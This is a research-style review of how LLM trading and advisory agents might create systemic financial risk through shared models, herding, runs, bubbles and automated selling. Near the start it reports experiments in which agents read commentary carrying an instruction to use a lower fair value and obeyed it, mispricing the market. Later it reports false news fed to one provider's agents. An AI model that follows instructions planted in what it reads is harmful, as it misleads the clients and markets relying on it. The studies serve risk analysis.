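In another set of simulations, every agent read eight pieces of commentary each round, all containing the claim that the displayed fair value was 25–30% too high and advice to use a lower one. An agent that is shown a fair value of $120 and corrects for a 25% overstatement estimates the true value at $96, so it sells at $100 when it should buy. The average gap between price and true value grew with the share of LLM agents, reaching five to seven times its level in a market of noise traders alone. With neutral commentary, all of the models' orders pushed the price the right way. With the bearish commentary, only 42% of Sonnet's orders did, compared with 54% of Haiku's and 68% of Gemini's.

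The researchers ran each condition only three times with commentary and five times without it. A fivefold effect is unlikely to be due to chance, but the ranking of the three models could be. The design is a larger limitation. The commentary contained an instruction, so the test partly measured obedience, and the market had no well-informed traders who could profit by buying the underpriced share. Each market also contained copies of only one model, so the results don't show how much a mixture of models would help.

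### How many independent investors there are

Kohli (2026), in *Decorrelating the Advice Layer*, a preprint by an independent researcher, estimates the effective number of independent decision-makers among AI agents that manage people's investments. The calculation has three inputs:

- *Provider concentration* (H) is the chance that two randomly chosen clients' agents use the same model provider. It equals the sum of the squared market shares. Kohli uses 0.66, based on worldwide chatbot use in September 2026, when one provider had 80.5%.
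- *Cross-provider correlation* (c) is the correlation between the views of different providers' models, before any personalisation. Kohli takes 0.48 from Ross and colleagues.
- The *personalisation share* (h) is the part of the variation in agents' views that comes from each client's own circumstances. Kohli sets it at 0.4.

Two agents on the same provider have a correlation of 1 − h, and two agents on different providers have a correlation of (1 − h)c. The average over all pairs in a large population is:

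ρ = (1 − h) × [H + (1 − H)c]

With Kohli's inputs, ρ is 0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48), or about 0.49. The effective number is 1/ρ, about 2.0, however many clients there are. The middle column of the table gives Kohli's results, and the columns on either side apply the same formula to other personalisation shares.

| Provider concentration | No personalisation | Share of 0.4 | Share of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
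| 0.66 (consumer chatbots) | 1.2 | 2.0 | 6.1 |
| 0.28 (business spending on models) | 1.6 | 2.7 | 8.0 |
| 0 (perfect provider diversity) | 2.1 | 3.5 | 10.4 |

Even perfect provider diversity raises the effective number of independent investors only to 3.5, because the models of different providers still agree with one another. Personalisation makes a larger difference, but Kohli gives no source for the value of 0.4 and tries values from 0.2 to 0.9 elsewhere in the paper. At a concentration of 0.66, that range gives from 1.5 to 12 independent investors. The 0.48 comes from the seven-model experiment and has the same weaknesses, and people's use of chatbots may be a poor guide to which models manage their money. Kohli confirms the formula's algebra by simulation, but this does not test the inputs.

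The figure also describes views, not trades. In Kohli's market simulations (see the section on automated selling), provider concentration does not increase market-wide selling.

Personal context might therefore restore much of the lost diversity, but how much has to be measured. Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert. The correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 with no loss of accuracy, which raised the effective number from about 1.6 to 2.1. Mixing two model families gave about 2.2. Making the model's answers much more random raised the effective number to 3.4, but accuracy fell to 62%. A real client's tax position and plans may make agents' choices differ more than a one-line role does, because they change which investment is right.

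Fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, could either increase or reduce the similarity between agents. Preference tuning made agents more alike, but firms that train a base model on their own data, as Hadfield and Koh describe, might make their agents less alike.

### When a better algorithm makes everyone worse off

In these examples, sharing a model does harm when the model is wrong in the same way for everyone at once. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) show in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* that sharing a model can also lower the average quality of ordinary decisions, even if the shared model is more accurate than the alternatives.

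In their hiring example, two firms each want one employee from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, independently of its rival, or use an algorithm that is more accurate but would give both firms the same ranking. The firms then hire in random order, each taking the highest-ranked candidate still available.

Suppose there are three candidates, worth $100,000, $50,000 and nothing to whichever firm hires them. A firm's own ranking puts the best candidate first 57% of the time, and the algorithm's ranking does so 60% of the time. The table shows the average value of a firm's hire under the Mallows model, one of the ranking models in the paper. In this model, each pair of candidates in the wrong order multiplies a ranking's probability by a fixed factor, 0.5 for the firms and 0.46 for the algorithm.

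| | Rival ranks candidates itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks candidates itself | $62,100 | $61,400 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | $63,800 | $61,800 |

Each firm does better with the algorithm whatever its rival does, so both adopt it and get $61,800 each. They would have got $62,100 each if both had ranked the candidates themselves. When the firms share a list, a candidate whom the algorithm wrongly puts last cannot be ranked higher by the other firm. The best candidate is not hired 12.7% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, compared with 11.6% when they rank separately. The same reasoning could apply to AI agents that compete for one-off goods, such as flats or used cars.

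Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that, however accurate the firms' own rankings are, some more accurate algorithm produces this result if two conditions hold. First, when two independent rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better on average than the second candidate on that list. Second, the firm that hires second must do better when the firm that hires first uses a less accurate ranking. The Mallows model always meets both conditions. Plackett-Luce, another standard model, never meets the first, and sharing an algorithm does no harm under that model. In one case with 15 candidates, a firm does better sharing its rival's ranking than using an equally accurate one of its own.

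The losses in their worked cases are small. Sharing the algorithm reduces total value by about 4% in a case with three candidates. With three firms and four candidates, each firm's result falls from 0.552 to 0.551. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the loss in a related hiring market and finds no serious risk to overall welfare there.

Raghavan himself has since argued that critics overstate the problem. Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, point out that one shared algorithm could average the scores of many separate ones. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this pooled algorithm chose better employees than separate algorithms did, and a single ordinary algorithm did worst. But someone would have to collect all the information and pay for all the evaluations that separate firms now make, which Hedden and Raghavan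 concede may be impractical. They expect competition to help instead, because a firm that looks at new information can find good candidates whom the shared algorithm overlooks.

### Rejected by everyone

A shared model can also affect who bears the losses. Shared models tend to give the same person the same result everywhere, a tendency called *outcome homogenisation*. The philosopher Kathleen Creel and several co-authors warn that an applicant rejected by one firm's algorithm may have no chance at any other firm.

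Kim and colleagues tested this with real résumés and job descriptions. In their simulation, up to 20 firms hire for the same job. Each firm uses a language model chosen at random from a set of 20 to rank the applicants, and interviews the top quarter. If the rankings were random and independent, only 0.3% of applicants would get no interview from any of 20 firms. With the language models, about 20% got none. If all the firms used the same model, the figure would be 75%, so using a mix of models helps a great deal but does not solve the problem. The 20% includes some applicants whom any competent recruiter would reject.

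Hedden and Raghavan reply that interviews matter mainly if they lead to jobs. If 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten end up without one whether or not the firms share an algorithm. Sharing changes who the ten are, and they need not be the same ten every year if the algorithm takes new qualifications and experience into account. This argument depends on a fixed number of jobs, so it is weaker for loans, where a lender that turns down one applicant need not lend to another.

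One serious objection to a shared algorithm is that it may stop learning too early. Suppose shopping agents choose between two coat makers, and the better one has a few unlucky early reviews. If all the agents draw on the same record and always pick the maker with the best average so far, they may never try the better one again, so its record never recovers. If the agents belong to separate groups that do not share records, at least one group is more likely to keep buying from the better maker and discover the mistake. In simulations of 1,000 such choices, agents using a single shared record failed to identify the better option more often than agents using several separate records. Individual shoppers have little reason to correct this, because they would have to buy a coat that looks worse just to improve the information for everyone else.

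## Herding and runs among AI investors

Investors can all buy or all sell at once even if they use different models and have independent information, because each may react to what the others do or might do. They have two main reasons to react. The first, which can produce herding, is that other people's choices reveal something about what they know. This is why a tourist picks the busier of two restaurants, even though the number of other diners doesn't change the food. The second, which can produce a run, is that investors who stay can lose money when others leave. A depositor may withdraw her money from a bank she believes is sound because every withdrawal by someone else leaves less money in it.

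### How an information cascade starts

In an *information cascade*, people ignore their own information and follow those who chose before them. Abhijit Banerjee described the mechanism in 1992, as did Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch in a separate paper that year.

Suppose trading agents decide one after another whether to buy a share at a fixed price. The share is equally likely to be good or bad. Each agent has a private signal that is right two times in three, and sees earlier agents' decisions but not their signals. If its evidence is evenly balanced, it follows its own signal.

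The first agent follows its signal. The second does too, because even if its signal conflicts with the first agent's choice, the evidence is only balanced. Each favourable signal doubles the odds that the share is good, and each unfavourable one halves them, so if both agents buy, the odds rise from even to 4 to 1. An unfavourable signal would lower the third agent's odds only to 2 to 1, so it buys whatever its signal is. Its purchase therefore gives later agents no new information, and they all buy for the same reason.

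The first two agents are both right with probability 4/9 and both wrong with probability 1/9. If they disagree, their choices cancel out and the next two agents start over. A cascade is therefore four times as likely to be right as wrong, so it is wrong one time in five. A single agent is wrong one time in three, but 101 agents who pooled their signals and followed the majority would be wrong less than once in 1,000 times. Adding agents to the cascade doesn't help, because nobody learns anything from their choices.

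Cascades are also fragile, because a million agents may be relying on just two signals. After a single unfavourable public report that is as reliable as a private signal, the next agent with an unfavourable signal of their own would no longer buy.

### Why moving prices weaken cascades

In a real market, purchases usually push the price up, which makes copying them less attractive. Christopher Avery and Peter Zemsky added this price effect to herding theory in 1998. *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* (Hansen and Lee, 2025), a Federal Reserve working paper, uses a version of Avery and Zemsky's model in which an asset will turn out to be worth either 0 or 100 lire, a fictional currency. Each trader's private signal about the value is right 70% of the time. A market maker, who trades with everyone, sets the price equal to the asset's expected value given all trades so far.

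The price starts at 50 lire, and two purchases raise it to 84. A trader with an unfavourable signal then values the asset at 70. She still thinks it is probably worth 100, but she sells, because the price already includes everything the two purchases revealed. Traders in this market always do better by following their own signals, so a cascade cannot start.

Cascades become possible again if the market maker doesn't know whether there is any news. Suppose it puts the chance of news at 15% and assumes that people trade at random when there is none. Two purchases are then weak evidence, and the price rises only to 58. But a trader who has received a signal knows there is news and that the earlier buyers probably had signals too. Even if her own signal is unfavourable, she values the asset at 69 and buys.

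| After two purchases | Market maker knows there is news | Market maker thinks news is unlikely |
|---|---|---|
| Price | 84 lire | 58 lire |
| Value to a trader with an unfavourable signal | 70 lire | 69 lire |
| Her best choice | Sell | Buy, against her own signal |

This kind of herding is temporary because the market maker keeps adjusting the price, which eventually moves far enough for private signals to matter again.

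### LLM traders and finance professionals

Hansen and Lee repeated a 2009 experiment by Marco Cipriani and Antonio Guarino, in which 32 finance professionals in London traded in this market in groups of eight. In each period, every participant said what they would do after a favourable signal and what they would do after an unfavourable one. A computer then picked one of them to trade. The two answers show directly whether someone is ignoring their signal.

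Hansen and Lee replaced the professionals with four language models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3 70B and Amazon's Nova Pro. These models came out between April 2024 and February 2025, so they are well behind those of late 2026. The table shows shares of decisions, with the AI results averaged across the four models. The breakdown of the human decisions comes from slides that Hansen and Lee (2026) presented in June.

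| | Follow own signal | Follow one signal, don't trade on the other | Herd | Trade against the crowd | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, news certain | 46% | 20% | 5% | 9% | 21% |
| LLM agents, news certain | 61% | 29% | 0% | 9% | 0% |
| People, news uncertain | 51% | 20% | 6% | 2% | 20% |
| LLM agents, news uncertain | 97% | 3% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| LLM agents told when herding pays, news uncertain | 19% | 22% | 47% | 7% | 5% |

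The LLM agents followed their own signals more often than the professionals did, and they never herded unless the researchers told them when herding would be profitable. Following one's own signal isn't always profitable, although Hansen and Lee call it "rational". When news was uncertain, herding would have been the better choice in 37% of the LLM agents' decisions.

The agents' written reasoning shows why they missed these chances. In nearly two thirds of cases, they worked out the asset's value from their own signal alone, which gives 70 lire after a favourable signal and 30 after an unfavourable one. In one session, earlier trades had raised the price to 62, and Claude 3.7 planned to sell after an unfavourable signal because 30 is less than 62. If it had taken the earlier trades into account, it would have valued the asset at 83 and bought. The same mistake explains why agents traded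 against the crowd when news was certain, since an agent that never values the asset above 70 will sell at 80 whatever its signal.

Hansen and Lee then told the agents in each period whether herding was optimal according to the theory. The agents herded in 47% of decisions, and their average expected payoff rose from 3.8 to 15 lire. Weaker encouragement to seek profit had little effect, whether agents were told to act as professional traders who maximise their firm's profits or that each lira was worth a million pounds.

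A firm that deploys a trading agent would probably try to teach it to profit from others' trades, so the last row of the table may be the better guide to real markets. Hansen and Lee simulated 100 periods of trading with each pattern of behaviour. The price usually reached the true value sooner with the agents that had learned when to herd than with the others. But the average error did not fall to zero, because a few markets got stuck in a wrong cascade. At least three quarters of the simulated markets ended within 0.13 lire of the true value, while the worst ended 99.99 lire away.

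### When LLM agents do follow the crowd

Other experiments find much more herding. In *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026) had populations of LLM agents recommend songs that no model could have seen. Each agent chose four of 48 songs by title, read the lyrics and decided which to recommend. Only some agents saw how often earlier agents had recommended each song. The researchers tested 13 models and ran eight separate populations of 720 agents for each model and type of display.

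When agents saw the counts, their recommendations moved away from those of agents who chose independently. This shift was about nine times as large as in a similar experiment with people, or about four times as large when the display also ranked songs by popularity. With the ranked list, the first 30 agents' choices predicted a song's later popularity better than its appeal to independent agents did, for all 13 models. More capable models herded less. With the ranked list, GPT-5 shifted about as far as people did, while the small model Gemma 3 4B shifted more than eight times as far. The comparison with people is rough because the human participants listened to different songs and chose which to download.

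The difference from Hansen and Lee's result more likely comes from what the agents knew than from prices. A popular song doesn't become more expensive, but Hansen and Lee's agents still followed their own signals in more than 99% of decisions in a market with a fixed price. Those agents knew exactly how reliable their signals were and could calculate a value from them, whereas an agent choosing among 48 unfamiliar titles has little to go on except the counts. Investors often face something in between, because they have information of their own but don't know how reliable it is.

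Herding also depends on how agents learn about others' choices. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) re-examines an experiment in which LLM agents followed the majority after reading a summary of other agents' answers. When agents had to work out the others' opinions from a discussion, herding shrank and sometimes disappeared. The paper also warns that models can recognise classic experiments and adjust their answers. This could affect Hansen and Lee's results too, since their experiment closely follows a published one.

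Cascades among LLM agents may still be predictable. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) measured how likely a single agent was to share a post after different numbers of its contacts had shared it. These measurements predicted how far posts spread in full simulations. Studying one agent can therefore be enough to predict a cascade, if the test includes the social information the agent would see in use.

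### Why a sound fund can suffer a run

A run doesn't require anyone to learn from anyone else. It requires *strategic complementarity*, which means that an action pays more for one agent the more others take it. Anand, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026), in *Ex Machina*, a European Central Bank working paper, study this in a simulated mutual fund with 50 investors, 30 of whom can withdraw their money early. Anyone who redeems a share gets $1 now. To raise that dollar quickly, the fund must sell assets worth $1.25, and the investors who stay bear the loss. If W investors redeem, each investor who stays later receives:

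Payoff from staying = (50 − 1.25W) / (50 − W) × 2θ

θ is the strength of the fund's investments, from 0 to 1. Suppose θ is 0.6. If everyone stays, each investor gets $1.20, so nobody has a reason to leave. If the other 29 active investors redeem, someone who stays gets only about $0.79 and would do better to redeem too. Staying is the better choice only if fewer than 20 others redeem. "Everyone stays" and "everyone redeems" are both equilibria, and which one occurs depends on what each investor expects the others to do.

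Whatever others do, redeeming is best below a strength of 0.5 and staying is best above about 0.76. Between these values, either outcome is possible. If the fund could sell its assets without a loss, this middle range would disappear.

The theory of *global games* explains how slight differences in information can determine the outcome. Suppose each investor receives only a private estimate of θ, with a small random error. An investor whose estimate is far enough below 0.5 will certainly redeem. An investor with a slightly higher estimate knows that others have probably seen lower ones and will redeem, so she redeems too, and the same reasoning applies to an investor with a slightly higher estimate than hers. Similar reasoning works downwards from investors with very high estimates, who will certainly stay. The two chains of reasoning meet at a single threshold. An investor whose estimate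 is exactly at the threshold considers every number of redemptions by the others, from 0 to 29, equally likely, and is indifferent between staying and redeeming.

With these numbers, the threshold is about 0.57. If θ is 0.55, the model produces a panic, in which most investors redeem because they fear that others will, even though the investments are worth keeping.

### Learning and reasoning investors in the same fund

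Anand and colleagues replaced the 30 active investors with two kinds of AI agent. *Q-learning agents* learn the value of each action in each situation by trial and error. They trained for 500,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated the training 25 times. The LLM agents were 30 separate copies of DeepSeek's R1-0528, a reasoning model from May 2025. Each copy read a description of the fund and made one decision. The researchers ran the LLM test three times.

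With only one active investor, both kinds of agent behaved almost perfectly and switched from redeeming to staying at a strength of about 0.5. The two kinds behaved differently when there were 30 active investors.

| What investors know | Theory | Q-learning agents | LLM agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact strength | Either outcome between 0.50 and 0.76 | All switch from redeeming to staying at about 0.56 | Some redeem and some stay in the middle range |
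| Exact strength, but the fund may default | Same as above | Redemptions continue up to about 0.85 | Almost the same as without default |
| Private estimates within 0.01 of the true strength | Switch around 0.57 | Close to theory | Close to theory |
| Private estimates within 0.05 of the true strength | Gradual switch around 0.57 | More redemptions than in theory, but some agents stay | Close to theory |

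In the default treatment, the fund either doubles investors' money or pays nothing, and θ is the probability of success. The average payoff is the same as before, so an investor who cares only about averages should behave the same way. The LLM agents did, because they calculated the average. The Q-learning agents redeemed even when staying was clearly better.

Their learning rule explains this. After each episode in which an agent stays, it updates its estimate of what staying is worth:

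New estimate = 0.9 × old estimate + 0.1 × latest payoff

Suppose θ is 0.8 and everybody stays, so that staying pays $1.60 on average. Five defaults in a row would lower an agent's estimate from $1.60 to about $0.94, below the certain $1 from redeeming. The chance of this is only about 0.03% at any given moment, but it will happen sooner or later in a long training run. The agent then redeems, so it rarely sees the payoffs from staying that would correct its estimate. This is the *hot stove effect*, named after Mark Twain's remark that a cat burned by a hot stove lid will never sit on a cold one either. The agent's redemption also lowers the payoff for those who stay, which pushes them towards redeeming too.

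Anand and colleagues tested this explanation by letting investors recover $0.75 after a default and lowering the payoff from success so that the average payoff stayed the same. The investors then switched to staying at a strength about 0.2 lower. Slower learning only delayed the problem. Continual experimentation would give the agents more accurate estimates, but the researchers consider it unrealistic because experimenting costs money.

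The LLM agents had a different weakness. In the middle range, identical copies with the same instructions formed different beliefs about what the others would do. Some expected everyone to choose the outcome that was best for the group, and they stayed. Others expected caution, treated both choices as equally likely or prepared for the worst, and they redeemed. The researchers had set the models' randomness to zero, so the differences came from tiny numerical variations between runs. This made it hard to predict the size of the outflow, which affects the returns of those who stay. If 15 investors redeem, the others still make a profit at a strength of 0.6, but at 0.55 they would have done better to redeem too.

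Private estimates removed most of this disagreement about how to reason. In one run with a strength of 0.55 and estimates within 0.05 of it, all 30 agents expected the others to redeem if their estimates fell below some threshold. Sixteen redeemed and 14 stayed because their estimates differed. The theory predicts more redemptions at that strength, about 22 on average.

Anand and colleagues argue that the earlier disagreement shows the model was reasoning rather than repeating a known solution. That argument is weaker for the private estimates, because some of the agents explicitly recognised the problem as a global game, a textbook problem. The researchers tested descriptions without equations or financial terms, but only when the strength was known. Removing the financial terms reduced redemptions, so the model's choices depended partly on wording.

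Bank runs can combine both mechanisms in this section, since a queue outside a bank may be evidence of trouble and also cause it. *Social Contagion and Bank Runs* (2026) simulates LLM depositors connected in a social network, including in a scenario based on Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic.

### Bubbles and price forecasts

Speculation creates another reason to do what others do. If traders expect a price to rise, they buy, and their purchases raise it. Laboratory economists study this by asking people to forecast a price that depends on their own forecasts:

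Price = (average forecast + 3) / 1.05

The 3 is the asset's average dividend and the 1.05 reflects an interest rate of 5%. The asset's *fundamental value*, based on its dividends alone, is 3 / 0.05, or 60. The price is 60 if everyone forecasts 60 and 80 if everyone forecasts 81, so even a forecast far above the fundamental value is almost correct when everyone shares it.

del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, ran this experiment with groups of six GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 agents. Both models followed trends, as people do. GPT-3.5 produced large, slow swings, while GPT-4 usually settled slightly above 60 if it could see its last few answers. In a second type of market, where high forecasts lower the price because producers respond by making more, neither model generally followed trends. In both markets, the agents' strategies varied less than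 people's.

One GPT-3.5 bubble ended after an agent lowered its price forecast, even though it wrote that it expected the price to keep rising. The lower forecast halted the rise, and the other agents eventually followed the price down. The researchers attribute the inconsistent forecast to randomness in the model's answers, so a more consistent agent might have kept the bubble going for longer.

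Later models often look steadier. In *LLM Trading*, Henning, Ojha and colleagues (2025) had groups of 20 identical agents trade an asset with a fundamental value of 14. The typical gap between the price and this value was about 0.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 0.9 for GPT-4o, compared with about 5 for GPT-3.5 and 21 for the average price across 19 human markets. But one of three runs that mixed six models in the same market produced a clear bubble.

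Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, examined such mixtures more thoroughly, using 15 models and a version of the forecasting experiment. They counted a bubble when the price stayed above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods. When models traded only with copies of themselves, some kept to the fundamental value and others produced bubbles. Mixed markets with identical set-ups sometimes stayed calm and sometimes had repeated bubbles, even when only a minority of the agents came from the bubble-forming models.

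The more advanced models contributed to this. Among agents that followed trends, they stopped forecasting the fundamental value and followed trends too, which could earn them more money and make prices less stable. A developer who tested one of these models only with copies of itself would have seen it stabilise prices. Mixing models can reduce shared errors, but in these markets it also made the outcome harder to predict.

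LLM agents that price a financial asset well may not price well in other markets either. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026), LLM agents traded in double auctions like those in Gode and Sunder's study, and their prices approached the competitive level less reliably than those of human traders.

### Faster crises and uniform behaviour

Jon Danielsson and Andreas Uthemann argue that AI will probably make financial crises more intense because it reacts to shocks quickly. According to Anand and colleagues, Danielsson and Uthemann developed this argument in 2025 with a global-games model. In the model, AI makes the change from calm to crisis more abrupt because it processes information better, relies on common data and acts faster.

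The mutual fund model shows how better information could have this effect. Suppose the fund's strength slips from 0.59 to 0.55. If investors' estimates are accurate to within 0.05, the predicted share who redeem rises from about 32% to 72%. If the estimates are accurate to within 0.01, the share jumps from zero to 100%. Such a jump is more dangerous when it happens quickly, because a central bank may be able to arrange a loan to a sound fund overnight but not within a few minutes.

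The Q-learning results support the fear that AI investors will all act alike, but the LLM results seem to contradict it. Hansen and Lee's agents herded less than people, and Anand and colleagues' agents disagreed with exact copies of themselves.

Copying others is different from using the same rule, and this distinction resolves much of the conflict. When news was uncertain, three of Hansen and Lee's four models followed their own signal in every decision. Their trades differed only because the computer gave them different signals, and if they had all received the same signal, they would all have traded in the same direction. Hansen and Lee deliberately left model monoculture aside, so their result provides little evidence about it.

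Another of their tests shows how uniformly a model can behave. They changed the signal colours so that red meant good news and green meant bad news, and explained this in the instructions. Claude 3.5 then made the wrong choice in every decision, buying on bad news and selling on good. Claude 3.7 handled the change, so newer models may avoid this particular mistake.

The LLM agents in the mutual fund agreed almost completely except where the theory allows two outcomes. They disagreed there because nothing in their instructions suggested what the others would do. A widely read news story could lead real agents to expect the same thing of each other and so make more similar choices, though Anand and colleagues did not test this.

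LLM investors may therefore act alike mainly when they receive the same information. In Ross and colleagues' simulated market, every agent read the same misleading commentary, and together they pushed the price far from its true value. Investors whose agents read the same news each morning are closer to that situation than to one in which each agent receives an independent signal.

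## Automated selling that feeds on falling prices

The investors in the last section sold because of what others had done or might do, but a risk rule based only on prices can also produce a sell-off. Suppose an agent manages savings for a client who wants their value to swing by no more than 12% a year. The agent keeps everything in shares while the shares' measured volatility, the typical size of their recent price swings, is 12% a year. Then prices drop sharply and measured volatility rises to 15%. To stay within the client's limit, the agent can keep only 12/15, or 80%, of the portfolio in shares, so it sells a fifth of them.

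If many agents sell at once when volatility rises, their sales push prices down again. Measured volatility then rises further, which triggers another sale by every agent. Rules that respond to losses, such as halving a client's holdings after a 15% loss, can start the same loop. Each agent does what its client asked, and the loop doesn't require agents to have any beliefs about each other.

### The feedback multiplier

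Let k be the further fall that each unit of fall causes. Suppose bad economic news lowers prices by 5% and k is 0.4. The agents' sales then lower prices by another 2%, which triggers sales that lower them by 0.8%, then 0.32%, and so on. For a first shock s, the total fall T is:

T = s + ks + k²s + k³s + …

Multiplying every term by k gives the same series without its first term, so T − kT = s, and therefore:

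T = s / (1 − k)

The *feedback multiplier* is 1/(1 − k). With k at 0.4 it is 1.67, and the 5% shock becomes a fall of 8.3%.

| k | Feedback multiplier | Total fall after a 5% shock | Shock plus one round of sales |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 6.3% | 6% |
| 0.4 | 1.67 | 8.3% | 7% |
| 0.8 | 5 | 25% | 9% |
| 0.9 | 10 | 50% | 9.5% |

The forecast in the last column is based only on how much one agent sells after a 5% fall, multiplied by the number of agents. It leaves out the later rounds of sales, so it is nearly right when k is small but becomes badly wrong as k grows. If k reaches 1, each round of sales lowers the price at least as much as the one before, and the sum of the falls has no finite value. Real prices cannot fall below zero, so something outside the formula has to end the process, such as new buyers, a trading halt or agents with nothing left to sell.

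Three things determine k:

k = share of the market under the rule × percentage of holdings sold per 1% fall × percentage price fall per 1% of the market sold

In a simple form of portfolio insurance, the agent holds three times as much in shares as the client can afford to lose. A client who has $100 and must not drop below $80 can lose $20, so the agent holds $60 in shares. After a 5% fall, the shares are worth $57 and the client has $97, which is $17 above the floor. The agent may now hold only $51 in shares, so it sells $6 worth, which is about a tenth of its shares, or roughly 2% for each 1% fall in price.

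If such agents hold 10% of the market, a 1% fall in prices makes them sell 0.2% of the market. If selling 1% of the market lowers prices by 2%, these sales lower prices by a further 0.4%, so k is 0.4. k would rise to 0.8 if the agents' share doubled or if *market depth* halved, where market depth is the amount of selling a market can absorb for a given change in price. At the original depth, k reaches 1 when the agents hold 25% of the market. Kohli derives such a critical share from a similar formula.

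A developer can test one agent to measure how strongly a rule makes it sell, but can't measure the other two quantities this way because they are properties of the whole market. Depth also tends to fall during a crisis, because buyers often withdraw when prices move wildly, so k rises just as the agents begin to sell.

### The crashes of 1987, 2007 and 2010

On 19 October 1987, the S&P 500 index of American shares fell by about 20%. Many large investors used portfolio insurance, in which computer models recommended holding fewer shares as prices fell. Carlson (2007), in *A Brief History of the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, recounts that the index had already lost more than 9% the previous week, which left the insurers with a backlog of sales. On the Monday, ten sellers, many of them portfolio insurers, accounted for half the futures trading by firms other than market makers. The Wall Street Journal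 had reported a week earlier on fears that portfolio insurance could turn a decline into a rout.

The crash shows that a simple, widely known formula can produce concentrated selling, but not how much of the 20% fall came from the formula. Some institutions sold early because they expected the insurers to sell, and demands for cash from investors with losing futures positions added to the strain. The crash also doesn't show whether AI agents would adopt such a formula or keep following it during a crash.

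In August 2007, losses hit hedge funds that used computer models to buy some shares and bet against others, to roughly cancel out moves in the whole market. One Goldman Sachs fund reportedly lost more than 30% in a week. Khandani and Lo suggest in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?* (2008) that at least one large fund had to sell its positions quickly, perhaps to raise cash, and that its trades caused losses at funds with similar positions. Those funds then cut their own positions, which caused further losses. Market makers also appear to have withdrawn money from 8 August, which would have made trades move prices more.

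Khandani and Lo call their account speculative, because funds keep their positions secret and the evidence is indirect. If they are right, separate firms that hold similar positions can form a feedback loop without sharing a model. But these funds used borrowed money, which can force an investor to sell, so the episode is a poor guide to AI agents that invest ordinary savings without borrowing.

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and largely recovered within about half an hour. A joint report by two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the Securities and Exchange Commission, described a fund's program that was selling 75,000 futures contracts. The program set its pace at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency traders bought contracts and rapidly resold them to one another, which raised the volume and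 made the program sell faster. The feedback loop therefore depended on volume as well as price. The crash shows how rules that look reasonable separately can interact badly, but the programs involved could not read news or reconsider their instructions as an LLM agent might.

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, simulated how LLM agents could worsen a crash the size of the one in 2010. Adding 400 agents whose model sells when prices fall deepened the crash from 9.2% to 17.3%. A constant k of about 0.47 would have the same effect. The result shows how much damage such agents could do, but it doesn't measure how likely real agents are to sell this way.

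### A simulated market of AI wealth managers

In an October 2026 preprint that has not been peer reviewed, Kohli simulates a slower version of the loop among AI agents that manage people's savings. The simulation takes its underlying price movements from the daily returns of 20 large American companies between 1990 and 2022. Half of the agents follow a volatility rule like the one at the start of this section, and 30% halve a client's exposure after a 15% loss. The agents check these rules every day and trade immediately, and clients consult them more often after large market moves. In the main case, the agents hold 5% of the market.

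Kohli measures how far the agents' own trades push the market down over five days, and reports the fall that is exceeded in only 1% of five-day periods. This *tail loss* is 0.62% when agents hold 1% of the market, 1.41% when they hold 5% and 2.16% when they hold 15%. It grows more slowly than adoption because Kohli assumes that price impact rises with the square root of the amount sold, so selling four times as much moves the price only twice as far. The estimates also vary a good deal by chance. Another set of runs, apparently with the same settings as the main case, gave 1.95% instead of 1.41%.

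Kohli then compares the agents with a traditional robo-adviser that assesses shares the same way but reviews each client only once every 21 trading days, with clients' reviews spread across different days. The agents' tail loss was 1.47 to 1.90 times the robo-adviser's, depending on adoption. At 5% adoption the ratio was 1.82, plus or minus 0.79, so it is very uncertain. The comparison mainly reflects speed and timing, because a robo-adviser that checked every client daily and traded at once would behave much like Kohli's agents, which follow fixed rules and do not run on language models.

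The feedback multiplier contributes little to these losses. Even when Kohli made price impact proportional to sales, gave every agent a risk rule and let agents hold 20% of the market, the estimated k was only 0.06, which would enlarge a shock by about 6%. Most of the tail loss seems to come from agents responding to the same fall at the same time, not from repeated rounds of selling. This estimate may be too low for a crisis, however, because it averages the agents' next-day reactions over calm and turbulent periods.

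Concentration among model providers did not increase market-wide selling. An agent that prefers one share usually buys it by selling another, so agents with the same opinions mostly move money between companies. Shared risk rules instead lead agents to take money out of the market.

Concentration among providers matters more when one of them fails. Kohli fed false bad news for five days to the agents that used the dominant provider, about 80% of all agents, and the market fell by up to 1.05%. When the same news went only to agents that used one of ten equal-sized providers, the market fell by 0.19%. But when the agents of every provider received it, the market fell by about 1.2% to 1.3%, however the agents were divided among providers.

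Kohli estimated the effect on real crises by replaying actual share prices and adding agents that held 10% of the market. In the crash of 2020, the agents deepened the fall from 39.7% to about 48.3%. In 2008, they made the lowest point slightly less severe, because they sold early and had begun to buy back before the market reached it. The replay treats historical prices as though they contained no automated selling, but funds with volatility rules already existed in 2020, so the 39.7% fall probably includes some of their effect.

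Kohli tested several remedies, including a limit that restricts agents to 10% of normal daily trading once their orders exceed 20%.

| Change to the main case | Effect on tail loss |
|---|---|
| Ten equal model providers | About zero |
| Sales spread over five days | −24% |
| Limit on agents' share of trading | −35% |
| Different risk settings for different agents | −52% |
| Slower sales, trading limit and different settings together | −63% |

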